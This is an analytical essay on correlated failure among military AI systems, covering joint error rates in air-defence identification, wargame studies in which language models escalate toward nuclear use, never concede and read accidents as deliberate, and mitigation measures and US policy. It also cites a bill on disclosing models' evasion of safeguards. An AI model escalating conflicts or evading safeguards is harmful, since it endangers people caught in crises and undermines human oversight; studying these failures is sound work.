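A small inaccuracy in the measured error rate matters because the calculation cubes that rate. If the true error rate on hard contacts is a tenth higher than the measured one, all three models will be wrong together about a third more often. If testers try each model on 100 hard contacts and see 11 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%, and the number of joint failures in 10,000 contacts could be from 0.2 to 7. With 1,000 hard contacts and 110 errors, the range for joint failures narrows to about 0.7 to 2.2.

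A measured correlation cannot replace this work. Suppose that the three models share a component that decides their verdict on 4.6% of contacts, and that they err independently on the rest. Any two of them have an error correlation of 0.046, as in the original example. But all three are wrong on about 9 contacts in 10,000 instead of 1.3, and the majority is wrong on about 20 instead of 36. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for similar reasons that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

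Analysts should also count joint failures directly, though a count of zero is weak evidence that the rate is low. If the true rate is 1.3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 contacts has about a one in four chance of showing none. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is no more than one in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the joint failure rate is no more than the 0.08 in 10,000 expected if failures were independent would take about 575,000 contacts without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

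The share of hard contacts is the easiest input to vary and the one an enemy can change most quickly. Joint failures rise almost in proportion to it, from 1.3 in 10,000 when a tenth of contacts are hard to about 7 when half are and 13 when all are. The majority's errors rise from 36 to about 170 and then 336 over the same range. A planner cannot know which share an enemy will choose, so a wartime estimate should give the whole range.

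## Comparing how models advise in simulated crises

Advice in a crisis rarely has a correct answer to check against, whereas a radar contact is either hostile or friendly, so testers can count how often two models misidentify the same one. Experts will disagree about whether a government should blockade a port or send an envoy, and nobody can replay the crisis to find out which would have worked better. Researchers can still measure whether models from different makers lean the same way, especially towards escalating the conflict. If they do, several allies could receive the same bad advice in the same week, and each would find that the others' advisers agreed.

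### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) invented eight nations, loosely based on real ones, and had copies of one language model run them. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences before the next day began. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points: no incident, an invasion and a cyberattack.

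Each action earned points: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A nation that took one de-escalating step and one non-violent escalation on the same day scored 10. The table gives the average score per nation.

| Model | Maker | No incident | Invasion | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
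| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | OpenAI | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. All of them also built up their armed forces, although they could have gained political stability by disarming. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day.

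Among the four models with safety training, the highest escalation score was four to five times the lowest in each scenario. The choice of model affected the score more than the choice of scenario did, so eight governments that all relied on GPT-3.5 would have had the most escalatory of these four advisers in every scenario. A model's developer was a poor predictor of its escalation. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 in the scenario with no incident. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions chosen by the version of GPT-4 without safety training, while the safety-trained version chose none.

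Models with similar scores can also give different advice. Llama 2 Chat had the lowest score in two of the three scenarios, yet violence made up 3% to 5% of its actions, compared with less than 0.3% for GPT-4 and Claude 2. Llama scored low because scores are the sum of points for each action, and it took only about a third as many actions as GPT-4.

The shared tendency to escalate may come partly from the game, just as haze can make two unrelated image models fail on the same pictures. Every run used the same nations with conflicting aims, the same list of actions and the same GPT-3.5 summaries. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), human participants also escalated, and both they and nearly all the models chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first. The size of the change differed by model, with ChatGPT barely changing and Gemini and Claude escalating sharply.

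### Where newer models agree and where they split

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 written scenarios, each with a fixed set of responses to choose from. The researchers inserted different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. The models' average recommendations differed significantly on escalation but not on intervention, cooperation or alliances. Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended force far more readily than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller Llama model chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger one, so here too models from the same developer could differ widely.

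Models from several companies shared a bias, often recommending less force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. When the models could choose only between force and no force, three of the seven recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, while none did so for China, Russia or India. American and British staffs could therefore consult models from two companies and still get advice with the same bias.

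These figures are averages, which limits what we can learn from them about correlated advice. Two models that each recommend force in 30% of scenarios might recommend it in the same scenarios or in entirely different ones. Jensen and colleagues asked every model the same questions, so they could compare the answers case by case. Outsiders can't, because the researchers kept the full question set private to keep it out of training data.

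The wording of a prompt can push models from different makers in the same direction. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level. The paper also estimates, from each model's choices, how much weight the model gave to strategic gain, fairness and legal norms. These weights differed systematically between Chinese and Western models, so an alliance that buys only Western models may get less variety than it would expect from the number of its suppliers.

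Real events are a harder test than invented ones. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the opening days of the Iran war, which began after the models' training had ended. At 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave each model the news published up to then and asked what would happen next. The models agreed most about institutions. After two missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus, the models expected NATO to stay out as an alliance, because it acts by consensus and nobody had triggered its collective-defence clause. No model predicted a world war at any of the 11 moments.

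The models disagreed about what individual governments would do. Gemini 3.1 Flash rated the chance of Britain joining the war "moderate to high", citing politicians who demanded it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to military facts, such as the absence of British warships from the Gulf. Gemini also rated Iran likely to abandon the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Claude rated a formal withdrawal unlikely. This pattern is plausible because questions about a treaty's text have fewer sensible answers than questions about a cabinet's next decision.

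When models rely on the same information, their agreement can be mistaken for independent judgment. On 27 February, the day before the war's first strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave diplomacy better odds than Claude did, relying on reports of "significant progress" in talks between Washington and Tehran. An analyst who consulted both could have counted two opinions in favour of diplomacy, although both rested on the same news stories.

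### Differences that shrink under a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 steps. Payne gave each step a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. At 175 a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, and at 450 it uses one. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of those ended more than two turns early.

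| Model | Average step without a deadline | Average step with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

The most and least aggressive models were 109 points apart without a deadline but 20 points apart with one, almost entirely because GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive. If this holds more widely, a commander who chose models for the variety of their advice in unhurried exercises might get much less variety in a real emergency. The evidence is thin, however. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also warned of an imminent first strike or the overthrow of the government, so the stakes may have mattered as much as the deadline. Models with the same average may also have made different choices in the same situation.

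No model in any game chose any of the list's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. A government that consulted all three models would have been advised to apply different degrees of pressure, but never to concede anything.

### When allies share an adviser

Allies consult one another partly so that a doubtful government can object. If each government's staff asks a copy of the same model for advice, objections that depend on separate judgment may never come up, and ministers may mistake the repeated answer for agreement among allies.

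*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) shows how little the behavior of many copies of a model can vary. In a game about drawing on a shared resource, 92% of the agents that ran on Claude, 95% of those on Amazon's Nova and all of those on Llama behaved as the same type of cooperator, so changing the supplier would barely have changed the result. None of the 540 agents took as much as it could, although 141 of them could stay solvent only by taking a lot. This is probably close to the worst case for uniformity, because the agents had no distinct personalities or interests, whereas allied governments would write their own instructions.

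The case for a shared adviser is that allies would send an opponent consistent signals and could correct a known bias once for everyone. Such a correction can take little effort. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera and colleagues' game, without an opening incident, on a small model, Mistral-7B. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and tried adding short instructions to the prompt.

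| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Instruction to plan how to balance aims and risks | 4.61 |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 |

The best instruction cut the score by 57%, a bigger proportional change than switching from GPT-4 to Claude 2 made in the original game with no opening incident. An alliance therefore has to treat settings and instructions as part of the adviser it shares. The lowest temperature also narrowed the range of scores across runs from roughly 1–12 to 1–5, which makes copies of the model more predictable but also more alike, including when they are wrong. Elbaum and Panter tested only Mistral-7B, chosen for its limited safety training, so it is unknown whether the same changes would bring models from different makers closer together.

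Allies that use the same model may still get different advice. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that a model may recommend force to Britain and restraint to India in the same dispute, and allies with different intelligence would also ask different questions. False agreement is most likely when allied staffs send the same question and reports to the same model, as they are supposed to do in a joint headquarters.

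### When opponents share an adviser

Two opponents might also rely on the same model, most easily if anyone can download it. This could make a crisis safer, because each side could run its own copy from the other's position and see what advice the other was probably getting. The one game Payne ran between two copies of GPT-5.2 is consistent with this. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

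*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of identical models with mixed pairs in four simpler games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. The smallest model usually betrayed its partner, and every larger model paired with it soon did the same. Similar advisers may therefore keep the peace only if both are cooperative, and replacing one with a different adviser can end it.

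Payne's game between two copies of Claude shows that using the same model on both sides may not restrain either of them. By the fifth turn, one copy was close to losing. On the seventh, it threatened nuclear strikes on major cities while the other made a much milder threat, and the copy that threatened the strikes won. The copies had different positions and briefings, so sharing a model did not lead them to the same choice or let the losing copy anticipate the threat.

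Predictability also helps an aggressor. Claude came to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 during play and won all three of their games without a deadline. A government with a copy of its enemy's AI adviser could look for that kind of weakness in private, before a crisis began.

Both sides might also misread accidents in the same way. In Payne's simulation, chance sometimes turned a nuclear-level move into a harsher one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. This happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and the models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Using models from different makers would not have helped here, since all three did this. Two governments whose advisers rarely suspect a malfunction would have nobody to do what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be a false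 alarm.

The evidence suggests that a shared model makes a crisis calmer if the model is restrained and more dangerous if it is aggressive, much as copies of one trading model could help or harm a simulated market. We also cannot infer how a model will behave toward copies of itself from how it behaves toward other models. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models on games with hidden roles. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the secret "werewolves" against other models, but only 37% against itself.

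### An experiment that would answer the question

To isolate the effect of similarity, researchers would have to simulate the same crises with different mixtures of models. Suppose each side has three allied governments, each with its own adviser, for a total of six advisers per game.

| Arrangement | Advisers within an alliance | Advisers of the two alliances |
|---|---|---|
| One model in all six seats | Identical | Identical |
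| One model per side, two versions from one maker | Identical | Related |
| One model per side, from two makers | Identical | Unrelated |
| Three versions of one model per side, from two makers | Related | Unrelated |
| The same three makers' models on both sides | Unrelated | Identical |
| Six makers' models | Unrelated | Unrelated |

The procedure would have five steps.

1. **Write the crises.** Researchers need several dozen, each in a version with a deadline and a version without one but otherwise the same. Some should contain an accident or a false warning that only the researchers know about. Those cases have a right answer, so the researchers can count misreadings.
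2. **Vary the information separately from the models.** Each arrangement should run once with a common intelligence feed for all the allies and once with separate feeds. Otherwise nobody can tell a shared model from a shared source.
3. **Rotate the models through the seats,** because the country a model advises can change its advice.
4. **Collect each adviser's recommendation before the allies confer,** since later agreement may come from persuasion.
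5. **Repeat some games with officers who receive the advice and make the decisions,** as people would in a real headquarters.

Researchers should record how often allied advisers recommend the same step and compare that with the rate expected if each adviser chose independently at its usual frequencies. They should also record how often any adviser objects, how far each side escalates, and how accurately it forecasts the other's next move. For the planted accidents and false warnings, they should compare the share that both sides misread with the product of each side's misreading rate.

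The analysis must separate similarity from the character of the models. For models A and B, let *Y*(A, B) be the average outcome when A advises one side and B the other. The effect of similarity is then

½[*Y*(A, A) + *Y*(B, B)] − ½[*Y*(A, B) + *Y*(B, A)]

The choice of outcome can make similarity between models appear to reduce escalation when it has no effect. Suppose a hawkish model always climbs to 850 on Payne's scale and a cautious one always stops at 125, whatever the opponent does. If *Y* is the highest step that either side reaches, games between copies average about 488 and mixed games average 850, so similarity seems to calm the crisis. If *Y* is the average of the two sides' highest steps, both kinds of game average about 488 and the false effect disappears.

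If one arrangement led to nuclear use in 40% of games and another in 60%, researchers would need about 97 games per arrangement, or nearly 600 for all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more in practice, because games that start from the same crisis tend to resemble one another. That scale is feasible, since Adl and Williams ran 3,604 games.

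### What researchers have run so far

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Rivera and colleagues used the same model in every seat. Payne played 18 games between different models and three between copies, but without alliances, and the copies of Claude and GPT-5.2 faced different crises. In one crisis, a challenge to an alliance leader, he ran both kinds of game. GPT-5.2 reached 125 against itself, while its game against Claude peaked at 575 and the game between Claude and Gemini at 850. These are single games, and Claude never played itself in that crisis, so they cannot separate the effect of similarity from GPT-5.2's caution.

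The closest design comes from outside military research. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a six-player game in which the group risks a shared loss if its members contribute too little. Six copies of one model played at 11 levels of risk, and other groups combined two models in every split from one and five to five and one. The same groupings would suit a simulated alliance.

Payne reports how accurately each model forecast its opponents overall. He has also published his code and full results, so anyone could check whether a model's forecasts were more accurate when its opponent was a copy of itself. Only three games were between copies, so the result would be a hint at most.

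## Reducing correlated failure and what each measure costs

Most measures against correlated failure address only one or two of its three routes: copied errors, chain reactions and lost services. Models from different companies may correct each other's mistakes, but they will all stop if they share a data centre that loses power. The table shows what each measure can do when it works as intended.

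| Measure | Copied errors | Chain reactions | Lost services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Sometimes | No | Yes, if the suppliers share no host or network |
| Models chosen for different mistakes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority vote | Yes, unless most of the models share the error | No | Partly |
| Physically different sensor | Yes | Partly, by exposing false tracks | Partly |
| Human judgment before the model's answer | Yes | Partly | No |
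| Staggered updates | Yes, if an update introduced the error | No | Yes, if a faulty update is the cause |
| Tested return to manual work | Only after someone notices the error | Yes | Yes |

Every measure costs money, time or accuracy, and several also give up some of the benefits of a common system.

### The case for common systems

The danger of friendly fire is a strong reason for allies to share systems. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. U.S. Central Command at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti fighter. If so, one crew repeated an error, rather than several units failing together. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit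 for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that Iranian pilots said on state television that their own intrusion had caused the confusion. They had an obvious motive to say so, but it is plausible.

The Kuwaiti pilot would probably have held fire if a shared display had shown every friendly aircraft. The pilot was already flying an American-made aircraft, so allies need common identification codes and track data more than common aircraft or AI models.

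A common model has advantages too. When allies run it on the same data, they avoid the conflicting verdicts that systems with different thresholds give, which a crew may have only a minute to resolve. It can also reduce friendly fire when batteries shoot without consulting one another, as in the ten-battery example.

A force can also test one product more thoroughly than several. Suppose it has the budget for 30,000 test contacts, and every product has one serious flaw that shows up on average once in 10,000 contacts. If the force buys one product, it has a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If it buys three and divides the tests equally among them, it has a 63% chance of finding each flaw and a 25% chance of finding all three. With a common product, one correction also protects every unit that uses it.

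The benefits of a common system are large enough that a force should start with one and add different systems where it relies on one system to catch another's mistakes.

### Buying from a second supplier

A second supplier protects best against losing the first, whether through bankruptcy, an outage or a dispute like the one that led the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's models. It does less to prevent shared errors, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

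The number of contracts can also overstate the number of models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists the eight companies that agreed in May to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of them also sell the computing capacity on which other companies' models run. Two units with different contracts could therefore be using the same model, or different models running in the same company's data centres.

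To keep a standby system from a second supplier, the force has to pay for a second contract, a second round of testing and more training. It also has to give the second supplier real work. Staff who have never used the standby system will need time to learn it, probably on the day the main one fails.

### Choosing and training models for different mistakes

A force can choose models by their measured errors rather than by brand. It runs every candidate on the same secret test cases, drops those that are not accurate enough, and picks the pair with the fewest cases that both get wrong. This works only against copied errors. The force may have to accept a slightly less accurate model, and must repeat the comparison after each update.

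Luck can also distort the choice. Among the 703 possible pairs of 38 candidates, the pair with the lowest measured overlap will probably look more independent than it is, so testers should check it on fresh cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* proposes a cheaper method, screening models by their writing style, but leaves open whether groups chosen this way perform better. It also recommends comparing complete configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, because these may increase or reduce the differences between models.

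A force that trains its own models can try to make them make different errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case, and find that it depends on why the models fail.

Some errors come from chance in the training process, which starts from random numbers known as a seed. If most seeds lead to the right answer on a case, models trained from different seeds will seldom all get it wrong. Let *q* be the chance that one training run misjudges the case, and let *ρ* be the largest chance that the same seed gives different answers after training on two different samples of data. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible datasets, the chance that all *k* models are wrong is at most

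(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

If *q* is 5% and *ρ* is 1%, then for at least 90% of datasets, three models would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time. But training methods with a low *ρ* need much more data. For a small number of models, Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model its own data instead.

Other errors come from gaps in the data, which new seeds cannot fill. Suppose one type of ship appears in one image in 1,000. An archive of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and every model trained on that archive may miss it. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 takes about 6,900 images. Cohen and colleagues conclude that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

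A force that cannot collect more data can divide what it has. Two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one model trained on everything and used twice. The proof of this assumes that the labels contain no errors and that some rule the model could learn is always right. Real radar data rarely meets either condition. Each model will also usually perform worse on its own than a model trained on all the data.

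A shared base model can undo these gains. Suppose nine out of ten base models lead to a 1% error rate on a certain kind of contact and the tenth leads to 31%, for an average of 4%. If three allies adapt three separately chosen base models, all three will be wrong on an average of about 0.6 of 10,000 such contacts. If they adapt the same one, that average rises to about 30, because one time in ten they will all have the 31% model.

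### Majority voting

Voting corrects errors that only a minority of the models share. In the earlier three-ally example, it cut wrong verdicts from 200 to 36 in 10,000. It would have left about 119 if the models' errors had overlapped as much as those of code-writing language models. The allies must run three systems on every contact and wait for at least two answers. If one system is down, the remaining two can tie.

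Voting can also hide disagreement between models. When a shared flaw leads two of three models to the same wrong answer, they outvote the one that is right, and a crew that sees only the result will not know about the dissent. The display should show how the models voted, and analysts should review cases in which one model dissented. Voting suits yes-or-no verdicts better than campaign plans, since three models will seldom propose exactly the same plan.

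### Confirmation by a different sensor

American nuclear warning depends on the most demanding version of this measure. Two different sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Under this requirement, which the military calls "dual phenomenology", infrared satellites detect the heat of the missile's engines and ground radars later detect the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite, as it did in 1983, but it does not produce a radar echo along a missile's path.

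The same principle helped Russia in 1995, when its radars picked up a research rocket launched from Norway. Satellites gave the country's leaders some reassurance that the United States had not launched missiles from its own territory, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). A force has to keep paying for a second sensor even in years when it seems to add nothing. By 2000, mechanical failures and a lack of money had weakened Russia's satellite fleet.

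Confirmation also takes time. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Under the instruction, strategic warning has to be unambiguous, but warning of shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad has to be fast, so commanders accept more false reports. A false report of a short-range missile may send soldiers to shelters unnecessarily, whereas a false report of a nuclear attack could start a war.

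Checking one sensor against another can fail if both send their data through the same equipment. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed submarine-launched missiles on their way (Borning, 1987), but no sensor had detected any. Engineers traced the false alarm to a failed chip in the equipment that passed messages from the warning centre. Hayes points out that the strategic and short-range warning systems share satellites and ground stations, so one fault could affect both.

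When a force uses AI, the part its two sensors are most likely to share is a model that combines their data. If that model misinterprets the data, the second sensor has not provided a check. The second sensor's data should go through separate, preferably simpler software, and the crew should see both results.

### Human judgment before the model's answer

People tend to accept what a machine recommends, a habit known as automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry warn that generative models encourage it by presenting articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. One remedy is to have an officer record a judgment from the raw evidence before seeing the model's answer.

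Suppose the model misjudges 200 of 10,000 contacts (2%), and an officer working alone misjudges 10%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 20 contacts. If the officer sees the model's answer first and accepts 80% of its mistakes, both will be wrong on 160.

With independent judgment, however, the officer and the model will disagree on 1,160 contacts, and the officer will be wrong on 980 of them. Crews will soon learn to side with the model, which removes the benefit. The method therefore suits a small number of grave decisions, such as strikes near civilians, made by people with time to think. A crew with one minute cannot make two separate assessments. The method also fails if the "raw evidence" is a set of images or summaries that the model selected.

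Applying the method only to a random sample of cases takes fewer resources. This will not catch most errors, but it will show how often officers find mistakes that they would otherwise have approved. Branko Ruzic, in Small Wars Journal, also recommends exercises in which the AI gives plausible but flawed advice, so that people learn when to override it.

### Staggered software updates

If a supplier updates every unit on the same night, any new flaw reaches all of them at once. A force can instead update a few units, watch them for some weeks, and then update the rest. Flying one F-22 across the date line before the other seven would have been a similar precaution.

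The rarer the fault, the longer the trial has to run. Suppose an update stops the software recognising a type of aircraft that makes up one contact in 1,000, and the trial battery sees 500 contacts a week. The battery has a 39% chance of encountering that type in the first week and an 86% chance within four weeks. Someone also has to notice the mistake, which is easier if the trial battery runs the old version alongside the new one and staff examine every difference.

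When updates are staggered, units outside the trial must wait for improvements, including fixes for security holes that an enemy may already know about. Allies will also run different versions for a while, which brings back the conflicting verdicts that a common system was supposed to prevent. Staggering also cannot reveal a flaw that appears only under conditions the trial unit never meets, such as a new enemy decoy.

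### Returning to manual work

If a shared service stops, or a shared model begins to make serious errors, units need another way to do the job. Under the instruction that Hayes describes, units report missile data by voice, in a fixed format, if data lines or the warning centre's computers fail. Units that warn of shorter-range missiles must immediately report any change in their capability that they expect to last more than two minutes. If a fault is producing false reports, a unit can disable its own transmissions until it has fixed the problem, which prevents a chain reaction by keeping the false reports from reaching other units.

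Such safeguards may weaken when they matter most. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile warning, which prevents accidental reports. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

Ruzic wants armies to decide in advance who may suspend an AI system, what manual procedure replaces it and how to preserve the records for investigators. Indecision would let the fault do more damage, while a hasty shutdown would remove a working capability. The April 2003 order that stood down every Patriot battery shows the danger of a hasty shutdown, since it left the batteries with no practical way to defend against fast missiles.

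The main difficulty with a manual fallback is keeping staff in practice, because those who use the software every day will lose the skill of working without it. The force must also keep enough people to do the slower work. Even so, the fallback may not handle the full workload. If crews can do a fifth of it by hand, commanders need a list of the tasks they will drop. The only convincing test is to switch the system off without warning during an exercise and measure how much work the units complete.

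### When redundancy makes a system less safe

Backups can themselves do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could reduce security. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains Sagan's three mechanisms and adds a fourth:

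- **Common-mode problems.** The DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but one accident destroyed the part of the aircraft through which all three ran. Two models with one training archive have the same weakness.
- **Shirking.** More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down. An analyst may check a target less carefully if a second model and a colleague will check it later.
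- **Overcompensation.** People take more risks when they feel safer. A commander may let batteries fire with less supervision because two models now have to agree.
- **Dedicated workers.** Norman's addition is that conscientious people defeat safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors. A crew under attack may click through a confirmation step without reading it.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another but argues that Sagan's warning doesn't show adding guards would fail, because the outcome depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

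| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the multiplied versions more plausible, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers do not seem to think that a sixth guard makes the rest useless. He adds that guards may fight harder when they expect to win, and that larger groups can require two people for each critical task.

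Other work supports a middle position. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, argue that redundant parts usually make failure less likely, but that managers expect too much from them because the parts rarely fail independently.

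Bunn recommends collecting data from exercises with mock attackers. He wants outsiders to design them because guards are unlikely to seriously consider that their own shirking matters. A force could test a second AI model in a similar way by planting wrong answers in an exercise, giving the second model to only some crews, and counting how many errors each group catches. If crews with the second model catch no more errors, it has cost the force money and given it false confidence.

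### What current policy requires

American policy in 2026 promotes more suppliers and faster adoption. The Pentagon's January strategy, which sets the 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models, also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, according to Kane and Chaudhry. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed in June, directs the "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors" and calls for robust, controllable systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office to check this nor funds the work.

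Under the memorandum, companies need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The government can therefore control when updates happen and stagger them, although the 30-day deadline leaves little time for a trial. The rule cannot prevent a technical outage, and an ally that licenses the same model would need its own guarantee.

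In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models, and any past evasion of safeguards or unprompted autonomous action. The bill sets these deadlines:

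| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The defence secretary issues the regulations | 180 days |
| A company reports a security incident, such as theft of a model | 72 hours after discovery |
| A company reports a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour | 7 days after finding that it is material |
| A company certifies that its information is still accurate | At least every 90 days |

Early reports of a vulnerability would help against copied errors, provided the Pentagon knows which units use the affected model. But each company would report only on its own products and could not know whether a rival's model fails on the same cases.

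None of these measures, as the White House, Kane and Chaudhry, and Vincent describe them, requires testing for correlated failure. The nuclear warning rule comes closest because it requires two kinds of evidence, but it does not require measuring how often both are wrong at the same time.

A contract clause could require the Pentagon's own testers to run a proposed backup and the primary system on the same cases before the backup is accepted, and to tell the commands that rely on them how many cases both got wrong. Ruzic would also let test teams block deployment, because programme managers can now accept a known risk and field the system anyway. He concedes that test data covering many allies' vehicles is expensive and slow to build, but argues that a friendly-fire incident would halt operations for longer than the tests would.

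### A choice for three air-defence nations

Suppose three neighbouring countries are joining their air defences and can afford one common radar model, three models with a majority vote, or one common model plus an infrared tracker with its own simple software. They expect 10,000 contacts, 9,900 friendly and 100 hostile.

As in the earlier example, each radar model misjudges 11% of the hardest tenth of contacts and 1% of the rest. The tracker misjudges 5% of all contacts, independently of the radar model. The countries could either fire only when the model and the tracker both report a hostile contact, or let the crew settle disagreements, which we assume it does correctly 90% of the time.

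The table also covers two bad situations. In one, the enemy sends 100 aircraft that are all hard for the radar models. In the other, a friendly aircraft type is missing from the data behind every model, so they all classify it as hostile on each of 100 flights.

| Arrangement | Friendly called hostile, of 9,900 | Hostile missed, of 100 | Hostile missed when all 100 are hard | Unfamiliar friendly type called hostile, of 100 |
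|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common model | 198 | 2.0 | 11 | 100 |
| Three models, majority vote | 36 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 100 |
| One model and tracker, both must say hostile | 10 | 6.9 | 15 | 5 |
| One model and tracker, crew settles disagreements | 77 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 15 |

On ordinary contacts, a vote among three models does better than one model with a tracker and a crew. That advantage depends on the models sharing errors only on the hard contacts. If their errors overlapped as much as those of code-writing models, the vote would call about 118 friendly aircraft hostile and do worse than the single model with a tracker and a crew. The vote also does not protect friendly aircraft of the unfamiliar type.

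Requiring both the model and the tracker to report a hostile contact causes the least friendly fire but lets the most attackers through. Letting the crew settle disagreements between them is a better compromise if the crew has time, since there are about 680 in 10,000 contacts. The three countries should agree beforehand on a default for when it doesn't. They could hold fire on anything that might be a friendly aircraft and fire on anything moving at the speed of a ballistic missile, which no friendly aircraft can match.

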